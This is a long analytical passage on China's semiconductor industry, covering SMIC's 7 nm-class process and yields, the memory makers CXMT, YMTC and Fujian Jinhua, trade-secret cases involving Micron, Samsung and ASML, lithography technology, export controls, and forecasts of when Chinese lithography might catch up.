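TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, although some observers had thought that chip might be a 5 nm one before anyone took it apart. STEEL Team and colleagues measured N+3's density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6.

SMIC reached that density with a more difficult process. TSMC's N6 uses some EUV, while SMIC uses only DUV and has to double its finest wiring pattern twice where TSMC doubles it once. SMIC also saves space by placing electrical contacts directly above the working part of the transistor, which TSMC does not do in N6. SMIC's engineers are now making their own design choices, whatever the company originally took from TSMC.

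The resulting chips use a lot of power. The fastest core in Huawei's processor draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core draws 1 watt and is 20% faster at integer arithmetic. Part of this gap comes from Huawei's core design rather than SMIC's process.

SMIC does not publish the yield of N+3. An analyst at TechInsights expected "significant yield challenges" because the wiring is so tightly spaced, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. The analyst inferred this from the chip's structure rather than from a count of working chips. The yield must be high enough for Huawei to sell phones, but it could still be low because Huawei has few other suppliers.

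SMIC's overall business is doing very well. In the second quarter of 2026 its revenue passed $3 billion for the first time, and its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Its share of foundry revenue reached 5.4%, close to Samsung's 5.9% (Evertiq, 2026, *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record*). These totals include many older chips, so they don't show how many advanced chips SMIC can make. Demand for its advanced chips exceeds supply, and in July fifteen Chinese chip designers were competing for its limited 7 nm-class capacity (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*).

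The government wants more factories to share the work. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, a Chinese competitor, because the government ordered it to. In August, James still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry. SMIC's processes may be hard to transfer even within China, and Hua Hong's progress will help show how much a company can learn from a competitor that licenses its technology unwillingly.

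### What a low yield costs

Without SMIC's own figures, outsiders can only illustrate how yield and extra exposures affect cost. A common approximation assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random, so that

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

Huawei's N+3 processor covers about 140 square millimetres (1.4 square centimetres), and about 448 chips of that size fit on a standard wafer. The wafer costs and defect rates below are invented to compare a mature process with one that needs extra exposures and has more defects.

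| | Mature process | Process with extra exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one wafer | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| Defects per square centimetre | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Yield | 87% | 50% |
| Good chips per wafer | 389 | 222 |
| Cost of one good chip | $26 | $59 |

The wafer costs 30% more, but each good chip costs 2.3 times as much, mostly because the yield is lower. The lower yield is partly due to the extra exposures, since every added step can ruin a chip.

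Huawei could absorb an extra $33 in an expensive phone, but the lost output is a bigger problem. The factory gets 43% fewer good chips from each wafer, and the extra steps also reduce the number of wafers it can process. The loss is greater for larger chips. If each process kept the same defect rate, a 600-square-millimetre AI processor would have a yield of 55% in the mature process and 5% in the other. Designers can build in spare circuits or split a large chip into smaller ones, so real losses would be smaller.

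### How much the engineers achieved

The main evidence for Liang's influence is timing. SMIC only got its better 28 nm process up to standard in 2018, yet it was producing at 14 nm a year later and making 7 nm chips within about three years after that. His experience at Samsung was directly relevant. But SMIC's engineers had been working on 14 nm before he came, and they used imported machines that incorporated much of other companies' know-how. SMIC would probably have reached 14 nm without him, though later. It is harder to imagine SMIC reaching 7 nm so quickly without people who had developed advanced processes elsewhere.

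Hiring kept SMIC from falling more years behind, but it did not close the gap. Export controls are part of the reason. Liang wrote in 2020 that full development of 5 nm and 3 nm would have to wait for an EUV machine, and SMIC has not received one. But SMIC was already four years behind at 28 nm and 14 nm, before the controls on it tightened, so it must have had other problems too.

SMIC spent a little over $550 million on research and development in 2018, while TSMC spent roughly five times as much. In mobile networks, by contrast, Huawei could outspend Ericsson. Subsidies came to about 40% of SMIC's revenue from 2014 to 2018, by an OECD estimate that Tiffert cites, but he argues that the state bodies investing in Chinese foundries cared more about output than about developing staff. Experienced engineers take tacit knowledge with them when they leave, and SMIC had high turnover. In 2020,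 17% of its employees left, compared with 12.5% across the industry.

SMIC may be able to match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process without EUV. STEEL Team and colleagues describe a possible successor to N+3 that would do this by doubling the pattern twice on more layers, which would cost more and leave less room for error. They expect this step to be harder than the one from N+2 to N+3, which took about two years. If it takes three, SMIC will reach that density in late 2028, eight years after TSMC.

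## Memory chips: Fujian Jinhua, CXMT and YMTC

Chinese memory-chip makers are closer to the frontier than SMIC is. In the third quarter of 2026 YMTC, in Wuhan, shipped 16% of the world's NAND flash memory, more than any firm except South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. CXMT, in Hefei, was the fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the other main kind of memory. Fujian Jinhua was about to start making DRAM in 2018 when the US government cut off its supply of equipment. All three companies began in 2016 with plenty of state money, but they got their know-how in different ways.

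### How memory differs from logic

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the working memory of a computer or phone. Each cell stores one bit as an electric charge on a tiny capacitor, which a transistor connects to the chip's wiring. The charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep refreshing it, and the data disappear when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps its data without power, which is why phones and solid-state drives use it for storage. Manufacturers used to fit more cells on a NAND chip by shrinking the cells, but now they mostly stack them in layers, with about 300 layers in the newest chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips that sits next to an AI processor and exchanges data with it very quickly.

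Most of a memory chip is one cell repeated billions of times, whereas a logic chip contains many different circuits, and a foundry's customers each bring their own designs. Industry standards fix how ordinary DRAM connects to the rest of a computer, so a buyer can swap one maker's chips for another's. The three companies that dominate DRAM (Samsung, SK Hynix and the American firm Micron) have also settled on the same basic cell.

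This uniformity helps a newcomer, which has only a few products to learn and can sell them to almost any buyer. It also makes a rival's process recipe more useful, because the newcomer wants to make the same product. Memory chips also tolerate some defects, since designers add spare rows of cells to replace faulty ones. But buyers who can easily switch suppliers care a great deal about price, so a maker with high costs may do well in a shortage and lose heavily in the next slump.

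### Fujian Jinhua

Jinhua had no DRAM technology, so it paid UMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, to develop a process. UMC hired three people from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, as TechPowerUp's *UMC Pleads Guilty to US Court Charges of Trade Secret Theft* (2020) reported. American prosecutors alleged that one of them had downloaded more than 900 Micron files before leaving. In September 2018 a grand jury indicted UMC, Jinhua and three individuals for conspiring to steal Micron's trade secrets, according to Crowell Trade Secrets Trends.

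In October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret. According to UMC (2020), prosecutors agreed to dismiss the original indictment against it, including the charge of conspiring to commit economic espionage. UMC paid a $60 million fine and promised to help prosecutors pursue Jinhua. But in February 2024, after a non-jury trial, a San Francisco judge acquitted Jinhua because prosecutors had failed to prove that it misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*.

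UMC had at least one stolen Micron secret, but no American court has found that Jinhua stole anything. Jinhua's acquittal doesn't rule out that its process used Micron's know-how, because a company can benefit from a contractor's theft without taking part in it.

By the time of the verdict, Jinhua had lost more than five years because the US Commerce Department had put it on the Entity List on 30 October 2018. The department's announcement, *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018), said the company was close to completing substantial DRAM capacity with technology that was probably of American origin. Officials would normally refuse licences to supply it, according to International Trade Compliance Update. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Bans Exports to Chinese DRAM-Maker* put the cost of the plant at $5.7 billion. American toolmakers soon withdrew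 their engineers from the site, and UMC suspended its development work.

At that stage a chip factory still needs the toolmakers' engineers to install and tune its equipment. Jinhua lost those engineers, its machines, its spare parts and the firm developing its process before it could learn much from making chips.

Nobody can say whether Jinhua would have succeeded if it had kept its equipment suppliers. *Taiwan's UMC to Pay $60m Fine to Settle US Trade Secrets Case* (Cheng and Li, 2020) recalled that people had once expected it to challenge Samsung eventually. But Jinhua was new to DRAM and UMC was mainly a logic company, so neither had much of the experience that helps a firm absorb outside knowledge. The case is good evidence that a DRAM maker needs its equipment suppliers, but it tells us very little about how much Micron's files would have helped Jinhua.

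### CXMT and the remains of Qimonda

CXMT also set out to make DRAM in 2016, but Washington did not cut off its supply of chipmaking machines in 2018, and it began production in 2019. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces the company's technology to Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in January 2009. CXMT's leaders have said they obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents.

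In 2015 Polaris, a subsidiary of a Canadian patent company, bought about 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications for roughly €30 million. Polaris licensed a large set of DRAM patents to CXMT in December 2019. CXMT was already making chips, so the licence probably gave it legal protection more than new know-how.

The most important design that CXMT inherited was the buried wordline. A wordline is a wire that switches a row of transistors on and off in a DRAM chip. Qimonda's engineers sank it into a trench in the silicon instead of running it across the surface. This shrinks each memory cell by a quarter, from eight units of area to six, where one unit is the square of the smallest feature size the factory can print. The trench also lengthens the path through the transistor, which reduces current leakage.

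All three leading DRAM makers use a buried wordline today, which is why a defunct company's documents were still useful seven years later. By contrast, a 2009 manufacturing process for logic chips would have been for flat transistors, which the leading foundries had replaced with FinFETs by 2016.

CXMT also hired people who could explain the documents. Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Siemens, Infineon and Qimonda, became a technical consultant in Hefei. He had run early development of the kind of capacitor CXMT uses. Wang and colleagues argue that he could tell its engineers which of Qimonda's choices to keep, and how to turn a cell that worked only in a laboratory into a volume product. They infer this from his career, but Collins's laser builders got the same kind of help from visitors. Other staff came from Qimonda's former research centre in Xi'an, which had employed 400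 to 500 engineers, and from American companies. Ping Er-xuan, who became a CXMT vice-president, had worked at Micron, SanDisk and the toolmaker Applied Materials.

CXMT then needed years of practice, and the city of Hefei largely paid for it. City investors put up 14.4 billion yuan of the 18 billion for the project's first phase. In 2023 CXMT's gross margin was −113%, so its chips cost more than twice their selling price to make. It didn't make an annual profit until 2025, longer than most private investors would have waited, and by then it had an accumulated deficit of about 36.65 billion yuan.

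### The South Korean prosecutions

Qimonda's best cell was in the 46 nm class, while Samsung was making DRAM at about 18 nm by 2016. South Korean prosecutors say CXMT closed part of this gap with stolen know-how. Wang and colleagues note that the prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT, where dozens of Korean engineers have reportedly worked.

In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing on the 18 nm process. That December prosecutors charged ten more people over a later Samsung process. They alleged that one researcher had copied hundreds of process steps by hand before moving to CXMT, and that CXMT's engineers had adapted the recipe to their own machines.

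Manufacturing know-how is rarely written down more fully than in a recipe with hundreds of steps. If even that recipe needed adapting, this fits what SMIC and other chipmakers have found when moving a process between factories. CXMT had engineers from Samsung to help adapt it and a factory in which to test the changes, while Jinhua had lost the use of its factory.

The defendants were individuals, and the courts did not need to decide how much time CXMT had saved. But the allegations concern the company's main product at a time when it badly needed a better process. The thefts proven in Huawei's case had much less to do with the products that made it large. Stolen know-how has probably contributed more to CXMT's rise than to Huawei's, although even without stolen know-how, the Qimonda documents and lawful hiring would have given CXMT a start.

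### YMTC and its two wafers

YMTC grew out of XMC, a Wuhan chipmaker that agreed in 2015 to develop layered NAND with Spansion, an American memory company. In 2021 YMTC licensed wafer-bonding patents from Xperi, another American company. YMTC had announced its own bonding method, Xtacking, three years earlier, so this licence too probably gave it legal permission more than technical knowledge.

A NAND chip needs memory cells and circuits that read, write and erase them. Most makers used to build both on one wafer, with the circuits beside or underneath the cells. The cells need long, hot processing steps that can damage fast transistors, so designers had to compromise. With Xtacking, YMTC builds the cells on one wafer and the circuits on another, so it can choose the best process for each. It then polishes both surfaces extremely flat, turns one wafer over, lines up millions of tiny metal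 contacts and joins the wafers. The circuits sit above the cells and take up little extra area. But YMTC has to process two wafers, and a bad bond may ruin both.

The method also suits a company with limited access to foreign machines. It has helped YMTC add layers using existing equipment despite American export controls, according to *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위* (권, 2026). NAND makers don't need EUV lithography, since they increase capacity mainly by stacking more layers instead of printing finer lines.

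YMTC is near the frontier in the number of layers. A chip it was selling in early 2025 had 294 layers, about 270 of them storing data, when SK Hynix had recently begun producing one with 321. Established makers have also moved towards YMTC's way of joining wafers, which is generally called hybrid bonding. TechInsights' *Outlook Summit Series* listed chips with more than 300 layers and hybrid bonding among the developments to expect in 2026. South Korean media reported in 2025 that Samsung, the industry leader, had agreed to license patents on the technique from YMTC.

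In sales YMTC is a little further behind. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, gives these shares for the third quarter:

| Company | Share of NAND bits shipped | Share of NAND revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 24% | 28% |
| SK Hynix | 21% | 19% |
| YMTC | 16% | 13% |

YMTC ranked third by bits, ahead of Micron, but only fifth by revenue. By these figures, it earned about 30% less per bit than Samsung, mainly because it sells few server drives, which fetch the highest prices. Counterpoint, the research firm behind the figures, expects servers to bring in about 39% of YMTC's revenue by 2028, up from almost nothing in 2024. That will depend partly on whether YMTC can win customers outside China. It also plans to enter the DRAM market, where its experience of bonding wafers could be useful.

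### CXMT's position in 2026

CXMT's share of the DRAM market nearly doubled in a year. The table combines Counterpoint's revenue shares with factory capacity estimates by Wang and colleagues. The revenue shares are taken from 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, except those for HBM, which are from Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

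| Company | DRAM revenue, third quarter | HBM revenue, second quarter | DRAM wafers a month, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 38% | 33% | 720,000 |
| SK Hynix | 29% | 50% | 595,000 |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | 385,000 |
| CXMT | 9% | almost none | 350,000 |

CXMT will soon be able to process nearly as many wafers as Micron, but it has less than half of Micron's revenue, partly because Micron sells more of the expensive kinds of memory and partly because CXMT gets less memory from each wafer. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have about 17% of the world's DRAM capacity in 2027 but to ship 12% of the bits, which would be roughly 30% fewer bits per wafer than the industry average.

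DRAM makers call their recent generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, in that order. Most of CXMT's output in 2026 is equivalent to 1z, which the leaders introduced around 2019, while Samsung already uses 1c, three generations later, in its newest HBM. CXMT can probably reach 1a without EUV, because Micron did, but Wang and colleagues think its yield at 1z is still below the 85 to 90% normal for a mature process.

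CXMT's profits make it look stronger than it is. In the third quarter its revenue was 118.7 billion yuan, seven times what it had been a year earlier, and its gross margin was nearly 90%. But demand from AI data centres had caused a severe shortage, and DRAM prices had soared for all producers. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT spends over 30% more per bit than the three leaders to make DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM, though this hardly matters in the shortage of 2026.

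### High-bandwidth memory

The gap is widest in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Reuters reported in October that CXMT would start limited production of HBM3E within two months, although only 20 to 30% of its chips were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, the chips performed closer to SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3. Samsung was already selling the next generation, HBM4, and sending customers samples of its successor.

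To make HBM, a factory has to produce good DRAM chips and then thin, stack and join them without cracking or warping them. For eight-layer HBM3, Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of CXMT's chips pass their tests and that 70% of the assembled stacks work. The overall yield is then 0.35 × 0.70, or about 25%. If each added layer is equally risky, going to 12 layers would cut the share of working stacks to about 59% (0.70 to the power of 12/8) and the overall yield to about 20%.

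CXMT has also had little commercial reason to hurry into HBM. Ordinary DRAM gives it more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM and, in 2026, better margins. At the end of 2025 it used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. The pressure to move faster comes from Chinese AI chip designers, which can't get enough HBM because the United States restricted exports of it in December 2024. Some buy it through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more. *CXMT's blockbuster debut in Shanghai sets stage for next test* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) says the company's new Shanghai factory is meant to produce HBM. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, though Huawei was shipping its own without naming the source.

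### Did acquisition fail in chips?

YMTC's share of bits shipped rose by nearly four percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026. High prices cannot explain the rise, because the measure counts bits, not money. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (Ezell, 2024) had said that CXMT and YMTC seemed to be making significant strides until about 2020 but appeared to have lost pace since then. That view was reasonable in August 2024, but it now looks wrong for YMTC and only half right for CXMT, which has grown enormously but still uses an old process.

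So acquisition did not fail in every part of the semiconductor industry. YMTC mass-produces NAND chips that are close to the best in the world, and its main advantage is a method it developed itself. In ordinary DRAM, CXMT built a major business from a bankrupt firm's documents, hired expertise and probably some stolen recipes, but it hasn't matched the leading makers in cost or technology. It is only starting to produce HBM, with a yield that an established maker would consider terrible.

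The memory boom has also delayed the next test of how CXMT copes with low prices. When memory was cheap in 2023, it lost more than a yuan on every yuan of sales. It has since improved its process and grown much larger, so it should do better in the next slump. But its costs are 30% above its rivals', and it could again need Hefei to tolerate losses.

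## Chipmaking machines: lithography against etching and deposition

SMIC, CXMT and YMTC learned to make chips on machines mostly bought abroad. Chinese toolmakers have done far better with some kinds of machine than with others. The two leading firms, AMEC and Naura, sell large numbers of machines for etching, which cuts material away, and deposition, which adds thin films. Chinese immersion lithography machines were only beginning to reach chip factories in 2026. The lithography firms and the etching and deposition firms all had state support, the same potential customers and engineers who had worked for foreign leaders, so these factors cannot explain the difference.

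### Inside a lithography machine

A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of the mask onto one small area of the wafer, then moves the wafer and prints the next. A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature it can print:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k1 depends on the rest of the process, and it cannot go below 0.25 for dense lines printed in a single exposure.

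Immersion DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. In air the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, but a thin layer of water under the last lens raises it to 1.35. With a k1 of 0.28, the formula gives lines about 40 nm wide, which sets SMIC's limit of 80 nm from one line to the next. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The standard EUV machine has a numerical aperture of 0.33, but at the same k1 it could print lines about 11 nm wide.

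The shorter wavelength changes almost every part of the machine, starting with the light source. A DUV machine uses a gas laser. In an EUV machine, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin through a vacuum at 70 metres per second. As ASML describes it, one laser pulse flattens each droplet and a stronger one vaporises it, making a plasma that emits EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second.

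The optics are harder still. Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air, according to TRUMPF's *What EUV lithography is*, an explainer from the German company that makes the laser. Engineers therefore have to send the light through a vacuum and steer it with mirrors instead of lenses. Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so after ten mirrors less than 3% is left. That is one reason a 15-watt source like the one unveiled in Shanghai in October is so far from useful in a factory. The mirrors come from the German firm Zeiss, which takes months to make them.

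The stage carries the wafer and has to be both fast and precise. Each layer must land within a nanometre or two of its intended place on the layer below. ASML's latest standard EUV machine processes 220 wafers an hour, according to the *Strategic report* in its annual report for 2025. Covering a wafer takes about 100 exposures, so the machine makes around six a second.

Software controls all of this and uses measurements of finished wafers to correct the next ones. Light blurs and rounds off very small shapes, so separate software, called optical proximity correction (OPC), distorts the mask's pattern in advance to make the printed one come out right.

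### ASML's suppliers

ASML has 5,100 suppliers. An EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, and several are among the hardest things in the world to make. ASML would have needed decades to match Zeiss at polishing mirrors or Trumpf at building lasers, so it concentrated on designing the whole machine and making the parts work together.

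ASML has also tied its most important suppliers to itself. In 2013 it bought Cymer, which made its light sources. It owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics, and that subsidiary supplies EUV optics to nobody else. ASML's contracts forbid its other core suppliers to sell EUV components to rivals. Much of the know-how behind an EUV machine has therefore never been at ASML, and stealing all of ASML's files would not reveal how Zeiss makes its mirrors.

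Even with these partners, progress was slow. ASML started its EUV programme in 1997 and formed a research consortium with Zeiss the next year, according to ASML's *Making EUV*. It had a working prototype in 2001, but chips made with its EUV machines did not go on sale until 2019.

### Export controls

Foreign governments began restricting the most advanced machines and later extended the controls to older ones.

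| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Under American pressure, the Netherlands stops ASML from shipping an EUV machine to China |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of chipmaking tools to advanced Chinese factories, and stops Americans from supporting those factories without a licence |
| July 2023 | Japan requires licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for ASML's newer immersion machines |
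| September 2024 | The Netherlands adds two older immersion models, including the NXT:1980Di |
| December 2024 | The United States restricts more kinds of tools and adds Naura and other Chinese toolmakers to the Entity List |

The controls on immersion machines came late and still have gaps. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. In June 2026 some Chinese factories could still get the NXT:1980Di, which is good enough for 7 nm chips, though a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would end this access.

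### The XTAL case

The best-documented theft from ASML involved software. Zongchang Yu, a former ASML engineer, founded XTAL in Silicon Valley in January 2014 and a second company, Dongfang Jingyuan, in Beijing a month later. He recruited engineers from the ASML division that made optical proximity correction (OPC) software. One of them, Wanyu Li, copied all two million lines of its source code to a hard drive. According to a news article reposted by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, ASML's forensic experts testified that Li then put part of the code on a server that about 30 engineers from the two companies could use. Li broke the drive's circuit board before handing it over as evidence.

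In January 2016 XTAL won a $27 million contract from Samsung, an ASML customer. ASML said that XTAL had replicated in two years what had taken ASML ten years and $100 million. XTAL's lawyer admitted that Li had stolen the code but denied that the company had ever used it.

A California jury found against XTAL in November 2018, and the court entered a final judgment of $845 million in May 2019. ASML (2019) said the award rested mainly on the research costs XTAL had saved. The jury also found XTAL's conduct malicious, which entitled ASML to punitive damages, so the total is a poor measure of the code's value. ASML could not collect the money because XTAL was bankrupt, but it expected to receive most of XTAL's intellectual property. The defendant was the company, although Reuters later described the judgment as one against a former engineer.

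ASML gave two accounts of who was behind the theft. Its lead lawyer told the court that the theft was "a plot to get technology for the Chinese government". After the trial, ASML (2019) said it had found no evidence of direct Chinese government involvement and that the thieves had wanted to enrich themselves. The lawyer had a reason to make the theft sound serious, and ASML had a reason to play it down because it sells many machines in China. The jury did not settle the question, because the judge had told ASML to keep to its allegations about XTAL.

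Dongfang survived. Yu left for China before the police could arrest him and ran the company in Beijing with government support. In 2019 the Chinese authorities granted the company a patent covering OPC software.

As in Hytera's case, the stolen know-how was mostly code, and the thieves had people who understood it. The code could help Chinese chipmakers get more out of the lithography machines they already own. But OPC software brings in less than 1% of ASML's revenue, and it would help little in building a light source or a mirror.

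### Engineers, salvaged parts and the EUV prototype

For the machine itself, China relied on people and hardware. In 2019 it began aggressively recruiting chip experts working abroad, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), according to Reuters. One recruit was Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, whose team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Recruiters for the secret project in Shenzhen sought recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers, who knew a great deal and were less constrained by professional ties. People close to the project told Reuters that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers.

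The project bought parts second-hand, sometimes through chains of intermediaries that hid the final buyer. It also used export-restricted components from the Japanese makers Nikon and Canon. Around 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from DUV and EUV machines. A camera films each desk, and anyone who reassembles a part successfully gets a bonus. This is a sensible way to build tacit knowledge, but it teaches the graduates little about how to make a part, which is the main difficulty with mirrors.

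The team finished its EUV prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The engineers had tried and failed to match ASML's size, so they built a machine many times larger to get more power. An institute in Changchun worked out how to bring the EUV light into the optical system, but the optics remain the prototype's main weakness. When Reuters published its account in December 2025, the machine was generating EUV light but had not produced working chips.

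The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, said the project was technically feasible and "just a question of timeline". He was probably right, but the prototype uses parts salvaged from ASML, Nikon and Canon machines. Even if it prints good chips, Chinese suppliers will still have to learn to make those parts, because second-hand auctions can't supply enough of them for a whole industry.

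### Immersion machines in 2026

Chinese engineers have made more progress with immersion DUV. The oldest specialist firm, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), had been trying since 2002. In 2011 it completed a prototype of a simpler 90 nm machine without immersion, but it never sold many. It mainly sold machines for packaging finished chips, a step that needs much less precision. Yuliangsheng, a newer firm linked to Huawei, moved faster and made the 28 nm immersion machine that SMIC began testing in 2025.

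In July 2026, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identified the manufacturer of the Chinese immersion machines as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology. Two state-owned shareholders set up the company in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) of registered capital, and it absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The Information, the news site that broke the story, reported that Aishengna's customers would include SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines, about as many as it planned for the year, and that chipmakers were testing them.

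CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that Chinese firms and local governments have an incentive to exaggerate in their announcements about lithography, because they compete for Beijing's attention and money. Its example is a machine from Hangzhou that draws very fine patterns with a beam of electrons. Chinese media presented it as an alternative to ASML's machines, but it draws point by point, which makes it far too slow for mass production.

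Aishengna, by contrast, has no website and announced nothing, and Potkin's anonymous source volunteered that its machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. That makes the report more believable, but the achievement it describes is also more modest. Analysts at JP Morgan said that performance over thousands of wafer runs is what matters in volume manufacturing. ASML's shares fell 8% on the first report, which looks like an overreaction. Bank of America estimated that ASML would lose only about 2.4% of its revenue even if China made all of the roughly 20 machines planned for 2027, according to *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* (박, 2026).

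### When China might catch up in lithography

About a month before the news about Aishengna, the AI Futures Project, a research group that makes forecasts about AI, published its lithography forecast with the website The Substrate. The forecast's two milestones are large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips with Chinese DUV machines and of chips at 5 nm or below with Chinese EUV machines. A machine that makes light, or even a few good chips, does not meet either milestone. The forecast sets no minimum number of wafers, but "large-scale" refers to the kind of production that TSMC began at 7 nm in 2018 and at 5 nm with EUV in 2020.

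They used two methods, both based on how long the same work took the first time. The industry method adds the years from the start of a technology to its commercial maturity to the year China started. The product method matches China's best machine in 2025 to an old ASML machine, then adds the years ASML and its customers needed from there. Each method has an early and a late version.

| Milestone and method | Time it took the first time | Added to | Result |
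|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry, early | 30 years (1988–2018) | 2002 | 2032 |
| DUV, industry, late | 27 years (1991–2018) | 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV, product, early | 8 years (2007–2015) | 2025 | 2033 |
| DUV, product, late | 11 years (2007–2018) | 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, industry, early | 23 years (1997–2020) | 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV, industry, late | 23 years (1997–2020) | 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, product, early | 12 years (2008–2020) | 2025 | 2037 |
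| EUV, product, late | 14 years (2006–2020) | 2025 | 2039 |

The results cluster around 2035 for DUV and range from the late 2030s into the 2040s for EUV. The forecasters call these base rates, or starting points to adjust in light of other evidence. China could be faster because it can skip some of ASML's failed approaches, such as making EUV light from xenon instead of tin, and can hire ASML's people. AI may also speed up software and simulation work, though probably not physical experiments as much. But Chinese suppliers are less experienced than ASML's were. Domestic producers of photoresist, the light-sensitive film on the wafer, have less than 1% of the Chinese market even for DUV.

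The July news does not refute the forecast, because neither five machines under test nor 20 machines would amount to large-scale commercial use. The forecasters already knew about Yuliangsheng's prototype and its aim of mass production as early as 2027, so Aishengna is at most about a year ahead of what they had assumed. If its machine is roughly equal to the one ASML shipped in 2009, the product method gives 2032 to 2035 instead of 2033 to 2036.

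The DUV dates have a bigger weakness. ASML and its customers took until 2018 to reach 7 nm only partly because the machines were slow to develop. The industry moved through the nodes one at a time, and nobody was asking for 7 nm chips in 2007, whereas a Chinese toolmaker can aim at 7 nm from the start. TSMC also had to invent a 7 nm process for its machines, while SMIC already has one that it runs on ASML's. The early 2030s therefore seem more likely than the mid-2030s, provided SMIC is willing to put the machines into regular production. The EUV dates are harder to dispute, because ASML's customers had been waiting for EUV for years and it still took until 2019.

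More optimistic forecasts are often about a stage before commercial production. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006, more than a decade before commercial production, so Patel's forecast for EUV and the AI Futures Project's forecast of the late 2030s could both be right. The Shenzhen project's goal of working chips by 2030 is also compatible with the later date. Similarly, Chinese academics and executives, including some from Naura and YMTC, have proposed aiming for stable production at 14 nm and trial operation of a fully domestic 7 nm line by 2030, when the current five-year plan ends. If China meets that target, large-scale 7 nm production could follow in the early 2030s.

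### AMEC and Naura

An etching machine feeds reactive gases into a vacuum chamber and uses radio waves to turn them into a plasma, which eats away the parts of the wafer that the printed film leaves exposed. Many deposition machines have a similar chamber, but their gases leave a thin layer behind. Both machines are difficult to engineer because the result must be even across the whole wafer and the same on the ten-thousandth wafer as on the first, but neither has to form an image, as a lithography machine does.

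Gerald Yin founded AMEC in Shanghai in 2004, after two decades in Silicon Valley at Intel and the two leading American makers of etching tools, Lam Research and Applied Materials. Several colleagues came with him. Applied Materials sued AMEC in 2007, alleging that former employees had taken trade secrets, and the companies settled in 2010 without a ruling on the allegation. Whether or not anyone took trade secrets, AMEC began with much of the tacit knowledge it needed, because its founders had spent years designing such tools for the market leaders.

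AMEC's etchers were good enough for TSMC to buy. In 2015 the US Commerce Department lifted export controls on a class of etching machines because Chinese buyers could already get comparable ones from a domestic maker. No government has had the same reason to lift controls on lithography machines.

Naura, a state-controlled company in Beijing, makes a wider range of machines, including etching, deposition and cleaning tools, and it too has hired engineers with experience at American toolmakers. Its revenue in 2024 was about 29.8 billion yuan ($4 billion), while AMEC's was about 9.1 billion yuan. Both were much smaller than Applied Materials, which had revenue of about $27 billion, but they were well past the stage of trial machines. SMEE, by contrast, had only about 4% of the world market even for the oldest and simplest type of lithography machine that chipmakers still use, according to CSIS.

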